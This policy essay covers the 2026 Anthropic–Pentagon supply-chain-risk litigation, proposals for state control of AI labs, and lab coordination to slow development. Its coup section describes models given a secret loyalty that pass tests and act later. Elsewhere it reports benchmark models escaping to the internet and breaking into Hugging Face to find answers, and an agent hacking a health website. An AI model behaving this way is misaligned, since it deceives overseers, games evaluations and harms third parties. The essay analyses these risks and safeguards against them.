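Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that already relied on them, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for its accounting.

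On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. His case rested on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days after the date on that memo, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here." By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

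Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

### Two courts and two laws

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. They reached opposite results.

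| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the law guards against | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other manipulation |
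| Decision | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | An injunction against the wider ban | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work |

Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, found that Anthropic could not do what Michael had warned about in his memo. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see what users ask it, change it or turn it off. The limits on military use existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin attributed that distrust largely to the company's public criticism.

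The judges in Washington considered what Anthropic could do before delivery. Anthropic trains some restrictions into Claude, and government users had already seen it refuse tasks. The majority thought the company might train in restrictions to enforce its contract, so that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, as MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The majority held that training restrictions into a model manipulates it, whatever the reason.

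That worry makes more sense for future models than for one already in use. But the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the government's evidence to explain why testing would not be enough. The clearest refusals in the evidence involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic helped fix the problem.

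The courts also disagreed about free speech. The Washington majority relied on timing, according to the extract from its ruling in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only after he refused the contract term. His refusal explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic better than it explains why Hegseth told contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

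Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in Washington, warned that under the majority's reading a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, even though Congress's words show that it had other threats in mind.

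Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Both decisions stand in the meantime.

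### Replacing a supplier

The Pentagon confirmed on October 5 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, five weeks after the original six-month period ended. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites people who said the military had used Claude until the week before, including in operations against Iran. Claude was part of Maven, the Pentagon's main system for organising intelligence. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools "are not just plug and play".

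Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which runs Maven, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir benefits if its customers believe that. But both accounts could be true, because a change can take months of work and still not disrupt operations on the day it happens.

Anthropic could therefore cause the Pentagon difficulties for a while, but it couldn't stop a military operation. It never tried to, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Competition among labs gave the government alternatives to Anthropic, and the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

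The government's power over Anthropic also had limits. Anthropic told the Washington court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet its revenue grew enormously during 2026, and investors valued it at about $2 trillion in November. The outcome might have been different if Judge Lin had not suspended the wider ban in late March, about a month after Hegseth announced it.

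Relations had improved by autumn. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* reports that Trump met Amodei twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon's announcement.

### Overruling a government or punishing a supplier

Supporters of the Pentagon think Anthropic tried to overrule an elected government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Michael also said that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception, which a commander in the middle of an operation could hardly accept.

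Foretek reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) that a Trump-aligned think tank has used Anthropic's own warnings against the company. The argument has some force, because if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic believes, it is odd for the company's unelected executives to decide how a democracy may use it.

Anthropic's supporters think the government is punishing the company for refusing the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that the Washington ruling exposes any American business to punishment for such a refusal, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians support its request for a rehearing, as Foretek reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (2026).

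The two readings fit different parts of the dispute. The Pentagon was entitled to reject Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, as Lin also accepted. But Anthropic didn't overrule anybody by refusing to sell, because Hegseth could turn to other suppliers and did. A refusal becomes something like a veto only when there is no good substitute, which might happen if one lab pulled far ahead during an intelligence explosion. The charge of punishment fits Trump's threat of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help with the transition, and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went well beyond protecting military systems.

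Congress could have prevented most of the dispute. If the law had clearly banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans and set conditions for autonomous weapons, "all lawful uses" would have excluded what Anthropic feared. Elected legislators would also have set the limits, rather than a company through its terms of service.

### How much control should the state have?

Proposals for state control range from the government owning some shares in AI companies to owning them outright. Yash Kalash, a policy researcher, argues that partial nationalisation has already begun. Recent American industrial policy gives his claim some support. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, and it has arranged to take a cut of some chip sales to China. But neither deal gave it control of a frontier lab, and months of government pressure failed to get Anthropic to remove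 two clauses from its Pentagon contract.

**Equity stakes** give the public part of the profits, which could matter a great deal if AI companies start to earn money that workers used to earn. They give the government much less say in how the companies are run. The Intel stake came without a seat on the board, and the government agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A tenth of Anthropic's ordinary shares would have cost about $200 billion at its listing but carried only about 5% of the votes, because of the founders' special share. A government that owns shares also loses money when it regulates the company strictly.

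**A golden share** gives its holder special rights, usually a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. The US government obtained one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company, and can use it to block the closure of some plants. A golden share in an AI lab could let the government stop the lab's sale to a foreign buyer or the release of a dangerous model. But a veto can't easily force a company to act, so an ordinary golden share would not have made Anthropic change its terms.

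**Public-utility rules** leave a company privately owned but require it to serve everyone on fair terms, often at prices that a regulator approves. They would directly address unequal access, because a lab could no longer give worse answers to customers it saw as competitors. But even without state ownership, a duty to serve every lawful customer would also have given the Pentagon everything it asked for.

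Price regulation could also worsen the race to build data centres. Regulators often let utilities earn a set percentage on the money they invest. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in 1962 that this encourages a company to invest too much whenever the permitted return is higher than its cost of capital. If a lab could borrow at 7% and earn 10% on every data centre, it would profit from building ones that nobody needed.

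**A Tennessee Valley Authority for AI** would be a federal corporation with its own data centres and models. Congress created the original in 1933 to control floods and produce electricity in a poor region. It served as a yardstick for private power prices but soon grew well beyond that role, and in 1939 it bought out the main private power company in Tennessee. A public AI developer could likewise start alongside private developers and eventually replace them all.

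The comparison works better for data centres than for models. A dam produces power for decades after the government has paid for it, but the authority would have to keep paying for new models.

The Tennessee Valley Authority has also experienced the political interference that a public AI lab might face. It funds itself by selling electricity, so it doesn't need money from Congress every year, but the president appoints its directors. In 2020 Trump dismissed its chairman over a plan to outsource technology jobs. In 2025 he dismissed enough directors to leave the board unable to make many decisions.

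**Full nationalisation**, which the journalist Spencer Ackerman supports, would make the state the owner of the frontier labs. The case for it is that private owners shouldn't control a technology that can decide wars and replace much of the workforce, or keep the proceeds. But Ackerman also helped the *Guardian* report Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by the US government, and nationalisation would give Claude to that government, which refused to rule out such surveillance in a contract.

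Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the R Street Institute, opposes nationalisation. He has long argued that people should be free to try new technologies without asking permission. A state monopoly would remove most of that freedom, because nobody could develop an idea that its managers had turned down.

Nationalizing the labs would also face practical obstacles. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. At their November valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI together would cost about $3.25 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year. The president probably couldn't act alone. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to avert a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do it. Even if the government bought a lab, its researchers could resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened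 to do in 2023.

### Who can say no to whom

A government answers to more people than a company does. Voters can remove it, and courts can make it explain its actions. When Lin forced the government to produce its evidence, the public learned that its whole justification was four pages long and came after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. Outsiders who merely disliked Anthropic's policy on autonomous weapons could not have forced the company to produce its evidence in court.

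These checks are slow and imprecise, though. Lin's final ruling took six months, and the next presidential election was more than two and a half years away when Hegseth made his announcement. People also vote on taxes, immigration and many other issues, so an election result may have very little to do with AI.

Companies face quicker checks, since a customer can cancel a subscription in minutes and a rival can offer better terms the same week. But these checks protect customers, not the people an army watches with a company's model. People outside the United States are even less protected, because they can't vote in its elections and Anthropic's surveillance restriction covered only Americans.

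The greatest difference between governments and companies is the power to use force. A company can refuse to serve people, mislead them or lobby against them, but only a government can arrest them. This is why democracies divide government power among courts, legislatures and officials, and why governments that escape those limits have done more harm than any business. An AI company with unchecked power would be dangerous mainly because it might come to resemble such a government.

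### When the two combine

The state and the company checked each other in the Anthropic dispute because they wanted different things. Much of that check would disappear if they shared owners or leaders. In their research on coups, Davidson and colleagues explain why AI would make such a combination especially dangerous.

One danger is that AI would let a ruler do without soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to obey. A head of state might replace them openly, by insisting that military AI put the president's orders first and relying on competition with other countries to speed up its deployment.

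Without any public order, the head of a lab could tell its AI workers to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty, which those models could pass on to their successors. The models might follow the law in every test and act on that loyalty only when an opportunity arose. Since a lab can make millions of copies of one model, a single corrupted training run could put secretly loyal models throughout the army and the civil service.

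A government that took over the leading lab and classified its work would create exclusive access to the lab's AI, even if its reasons were good and no AI was disloyal.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. In the estimates in Forethought's newsletter, most of the risk of extreme concentration also comes from routes that involve a head of government. That makes sense, because a president already has an army, a police force and the legal right to command them, but has no guarantee that people will obey an unlawful order. AI could provide that guarantee.

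Companies and the state already mix in less dramatic ways. On September 30 Hegseth set up Project Meridian to advise on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a frontier lab, and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the defence firm Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over its secrecy, and in November a judge called its work "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to keep its records, according to International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The lawsuit has not established that anyone broke the law, but people who sell AI to the military are helping to decide what it will need, and the public can't observe their work.

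### One project or several

Some people want to merge the labs into a single national project. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A single project could delay a model for more safety tests without losing customers to an American rival. It could also concentrate its guards and security engineers in one place.

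A calculation with invented numbers shows why the security argument is attractive. Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance per year of losing their best model to thieves. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A single project with the same 10% risk would be four times safer. It would be a more tempting target, but it would still be safer unless its risk rose above 41%. This assumes that every lab's model is worth stealing and that security works. Security failed at the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design.

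The argument about racing is weaker, because merging American labs would not slow Chinese ones, and China might respond to an openly national project by speeding up.

For preventing a coup, several suppliers are better. Suppose the military buys AI from three companies, each with a 5% chance of having given its models a secret loyalty, and that a plot needs two of the three systems to succeed. The chance of that is

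3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 5% for a single supplier. The chance that at least one system is disloyal does rise, to about 14%, but the other two could help to expose or resist it. Thieves need only one lab to fail, while plotters in this example need two, so the same increase in the number of labs makes theft more likely and a coup less likely.

The calculation depends on the companies being independent. If all three trained on the outputs of the same model, they might inherit the same hidden loyalty. If one president could order all three to change their models, they would in effect be a single supplier.

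A merger would also remove checks that are harder to measure. Researchers who distrust their lab can now leave for another, and rival labs have an incentive to test one another's claims. If a single government project had built Claude, Amodei and Hegseth would have been officials in the same organisation, and their argument about surveillance might have ended in a classified meeting, with nobody able to sue. Because the government already has an army, losing these checks would be more dangerous than having several labs to protect. The government can improve security without a merger by setting standards for private labs and helping the labs meet them.

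### Dividing control

Outside audits are the best answer to secret loyalties. Auditors would need to see how a lab trains its models, because a model with a secret loyalty could behave perfectly during tests. They would also need to be independent of both the lab and the president. But an audit does little about AI that is openly loyal to a leader, since there is nothing to uncover.

Splitting control deals better with open loyalty. The law could require two bodies, for instance the Pentagon and an inspector who answers to Congress, to approve any change to the instructions or training of military AI. Neither could then turn the system into a private army without the other's agreement. Requiring two approvals would slow urgent changes, so it suits the basic rules about whom a model obeys better than it suits everyday settings.

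Davidson and colleagues also want labs to share their strongest models with several institutions, and want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If Congress and the courts had models as good as the president's, they would have a better chance of spotting a plot. Using several suppliers also answers Thayer's worry about a vendor that reserves control, because the Pentagon could switch suppliers if one refused. But the military would have to keep the alternatives installed and tested, since finding and fitting a replacement during a war took the Pentagon seven months.

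Cotra's rule that models must obey the law is the safeguard closest to a soldier's duty to refuse an illegal order. The Washington ruling may discourage companies from adopting that rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, according to the majority, what matters is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". By that reasoning, a defence secretary might label a model a supply-chain risk for refusing an order that the secretary considered lawful. The full court could narrow the ruling, or Congress could amend the law to say that training a model to refuse illegal orders isn't manipulation.

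## Acting alone and acting together: the 2026 attempt to slow development

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms without anyone else's help. A lab would find it harder to slow AI development alone, because rivals that kept going might take its customers, investors and researchers. In 2026 the leaders of the top labs said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, but their labs kept advancing it. This apparent hypocrisy can occur even when everyone means what they say.

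### Two labs in a race

Suppose two labs each decide whether to slow down or race. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

If lab B slows down, lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each lab would still gain by breaking it.

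A penalty does help. If a regulator takes *p* from any lab that races, racing alone is worth 4 − *p* and racing together is worth 1 − *p*. Once *p* is greater than 1, slowing down is the better choice whatever the other lab does. With a penalty of 1.5, a lab gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by slowing down if the other lab slows down. If the other lab races, it gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by slowing down.

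In 2025, OpenAI updated its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out.

Real labs differ from the two in the table, partly because they deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each lab slows down until the other races, and then races for good. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be how much a lab values the next round compared with the present one. Slowing down is then better when

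3 ÷ (1 − *d*) > 4 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), or *d* > 1/3.

So two labs that care enough about the future can restrain themselves without a regulator. But if each needs two rounds to notice that the other has cheated, *d* has to be above 0.58. Inspectors who catch cheating early therefore make restraint easier. An intelligence explosion would make it harder, because future rounds matter little if the next one might decide the race.

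The labs also share the danger. Suppose each lab that races does harm *h* to both labs. As with the penalty, a lab no longer gains by racing once *h* is greater than 1. But a lab that thinks only of itself ignores the harm to everyone else. If *h* is 0.5 and the harm to the rest of the world is 100, both labs still race.

A lab may also race because it distrusts its rivals. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a lab that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. That lab would consider it more dangerous to stop alone than to keep going. Every lab can reason this way if each believes it is the most careful.

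An American penalty would not reach labs in China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. They learn from American models and from methods that American labs have already shown to work. If American labs released models later, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting American labs' computing power would shrink their lead, but probably not eliminate it.

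Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less confident that the United States can act alone. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. The two analyses are compatible, because a lead of half a year may leave room for a delay of a few months, but a delay of many years would need China's agreement.

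### Resignations and cancelled subscriptions

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years working on pretraining there and at OpenAI. He believed both companies were behaving irresponsibly and the whole industry was "gambling with our lives". Sharma and Monalisa note in their Indian Express column on the resignation that researchers still at Anthropic publicly echoed parts of his warning, which made it harder to dismiss.

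Losing one researcher hardly slows a lab with thousands of employees. Coxon's main effect was on the public. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said his post reached people far outside the AI world, and the musicians Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers were posting about it.

His post also came at a good time, and might have attracted little notice a year earlier. Many Americans were already angry about data centres, and in July OpenAI had lost control of models it was testing on a hacking benchmark. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and broke into the model library Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold the benchmark's answers.

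On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further than Coxon and urged others to resign too, in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If enough people followed his advice, the labs would have fewer skilled staff and less credibility. But a lab can replace a cautious researcher with a less cautious one, and people who leave lose their influence inside the lab. Resigning is also a collective action problem, since each person gives up a salary and that influence, while one departure may barely affect the lab. When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together in 2023, they got Altman reinstated.

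Customers give up less by switching. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps at the end of February, after OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon. That protest was about military use rather than the speed of AI development, and most people who leave one frontier lab go to another. Switching can still reward the more careful lab, so in the two-lab example a lab loses less by slowing down alone.

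Individual subscribers have little financial influence on AI labs. If a million people cancelled $20-a-month subscriptions, a lab would lose $240 million a year, which Anthropic earns in about two days. A few large companies could have more influence by making safety a condition of their contracts.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to align the model better and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress in January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers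 had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The group uses a computer model of AI research in which computing power, human researchers and AI systems produce better training methods. These methods lead to better AI systems, which speed up the research. The forecasters run the model many times with different assumptions, compare the dates with and without the delay, and take the median difference. Lifland thinks the result is slightly too low.

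The estimate is so small because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. If better methods made training three times as efficient each year, to use a hypothetical rate, a run that began six weeks late would get about 13% more out of the same chips, which would make up for part of the lost time.

This doesn't settle whether a company can achieve anything by slowing down alone. The figure of two to three days comes from a simulation and measures only time. It doesn't account for what the engineers achieved with the extra weeks or whether other labs responded. The delay, though short, could matter a great deal if better security stops someone from stealing the model.

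Outsiders can't check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. In its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, the company had told investors about a delay of more than a month. The blogger therefore believes Anthropic postponed something, but notes that the company's new products still came out before its stock market listing.

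We also don't know what the delay cost. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but some funds had to buy the shares that day because the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, describes a better experiment in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). One lab would stop training frontier models, and perhaps stop smaller research into new capabilities. It would move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed.

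In the two-lab example, a lab that slows down for one round while the other races lowers its payoff by 1. If the other lab then follows, each later round is worth 3 instead of 1. With five rounds left after the first, that is a total gain of 10, so slowing down is worth trying if the other lab is more than 10% likely to follow. This assumes that the lab can rejoin the race without a lasting disadvantage, which is doubtful if AI research is speeding up.

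### What the labs signed and proposed

By the time Anthropic announced its delay, lab employees and executives had tried several times to act together.

| Joint act or proposal | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody | Nobody |
| Lab leaders' call, September | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises to admit outside evaluators | Nobody outside the two companies |
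| White House accord, September 29 | The six companies that signed, voluntarily | Each company's own board |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Every American frontier lab, if Congress passes it | The government |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | Nobody, until labs agree to them | Nobody yet |

**The employees' letter**, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in late July. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. The Decoder counted more than 1,200 signatures in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and Fist and Khan later counted more than 1,300 in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

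The signatories disagreed about what should come next. John Schulman of Thinking Machines preferred that the labs design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. Many people were willing to sign partly because the letter committed them to very little.

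**The September call** began with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which the head of Anthropic proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

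Evaluators are useful because they can detect broken promises, as the repeated version of the two-lab example requires. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither lab has provided the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

**The White House accord** is a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord*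 notes that the accord creates no government auditor and no common method of testing. The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI.

The technology policy writer James Görgen objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company. An incident described in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) is a good reason to want such an authority. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into the website of Australia's public health system, and it told the Australian government on September 10, through a public mailbox.

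**Amodei's November proposals** would give the government that authority. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab. The government could block a dangerous model's release or its use inside the lab. Amodei also wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic is meanwhile trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

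The waiting period is the most specific of these ideas. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by about four months and a 14-day wait by just over one month. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

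Zvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that risk assessments alone would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's AI law and another of its own, so a company could satisfy the legal version and follow different rules in practice. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs can use for AI research. A cap would not require judging how dangerous each model is, which nobody can yet do reliably.

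**OpenAI proposed capability limits** a few hours after Amodei's announcement. Under the proposal from Altman and Greg Brockman, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity and published figures for its own models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

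Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Labs could stay within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A limit is hard to enforce if the labs can't agree on what it measures.

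### Would a joint slowdown protect the leaders?

The two-lab example also describes a price-fixing cartel. Two companies that both charge high prices do well, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so without an agreement both end up charging less. Competition law prohibits such agreements because customers benefit from the lower prices. A joint slowdown could make AI safer, or it could let the labs save money on research and leave their customers with worse products, or both.

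On September 18, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let the labs discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver.

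American law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but competitors may hold the same opinion. The subscribers need to show that the companies agreed to do something, and Musk's three words are weak evidence of that. A detailed private deal to delay new models would be much riskier legally. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price because, it said, cheap engineering endangered the public. The court would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful.

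Companies have far more freedom to ask for a law together than to make a private agreement. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961, even when the companies hope to hurt their competitors. This gives labs that want to slow down a reason to go through Congress.

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could specify which subjects the labs may discuss, such as how to test for dangerous abilities, without letting them fix prices or release dates. But it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers, so labs that wanted to limit their speed together would still need a law or have to risk being sued.

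David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a different complaint, calling Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times made a similar charge about the September essay, calling it an attempt to hold China back with "regulatory monopolies".

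This charge has some force because the large labs could easily afford compliance costs that would keep new labs out. If audits and risk assessments cost every frontier lab $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026, but 20% of a new lab's $500 million budget.

Other parts of the plan would hurt the leading labs most. The waiting period covers models with significantly greater capabilities than existing ones, so a lab that was catching up could keep using its own models while the leader waited. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted regulation only for protection would probably ask for the opposite. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, but a law can be good for the public even if one of its supporters expects to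 profit.

Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that a new regulatory system should not be easy to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies, and should not put cautious labs at a disadvantage. These two conditions are a more useful test than motive. Rules that apply only to the most capable models are more likely to meet both than a licence that every developer needs. Customers who dislike the leaders' terms could also still use open-weight models from China.

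By the same test, the White House accord is more worrying than Amodei's plan. The companies that signed it will meet regularly to write their own standards. Görgen reports that since July, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also been planning a standards body that would decide how labs report incidents. Smaller developers, customers and foreign governments have no vote in either arrangement.

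### How one act leads to another

The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how a single person can set off a much larger movement. In a group of 100 employees deciding whether to sign a letter, one might sign whatever happens, another once one colleague has signed, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 have signed. If the second employee instead waits for two signatures, the first employee signs and nobody follows, even though the group's opinions are almost the same as before.

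This makes it hard to tell in advance whether an individual act will be futile. More than 1,000 people had signed the July letter by the time Coxon resigned, which may have made it easier for his former colleagues to agree with him in public. Alberto thinks Coxon's resignation in turn helped Amodei's essay to be well received. Altman then matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators, and by the end of September six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors.

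The order of events doesn't prove that each one caused the next. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed everyone at once, and Altman had already said in July that labs might have to pace development. Altman's promise on evaluators is the clearest case of influence, because he made it in direct response to Amodei.

Amodei describes a similar process in hiring. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few of them have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Zvi points out that Anthropic sets a mixed example, because by building frontier models it also encourages its rivals to build them faster.

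Companies copy each other's voluntary measures most readily when those measures demand little. OpenAI copied the promise to admit evaluators, but when Anthropic announced a six-week training delay, OpenAI didn't announce one. A more demanding step would probably need a legal penalty to enforce it, and Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" when he rejected the September call for a slowdown.

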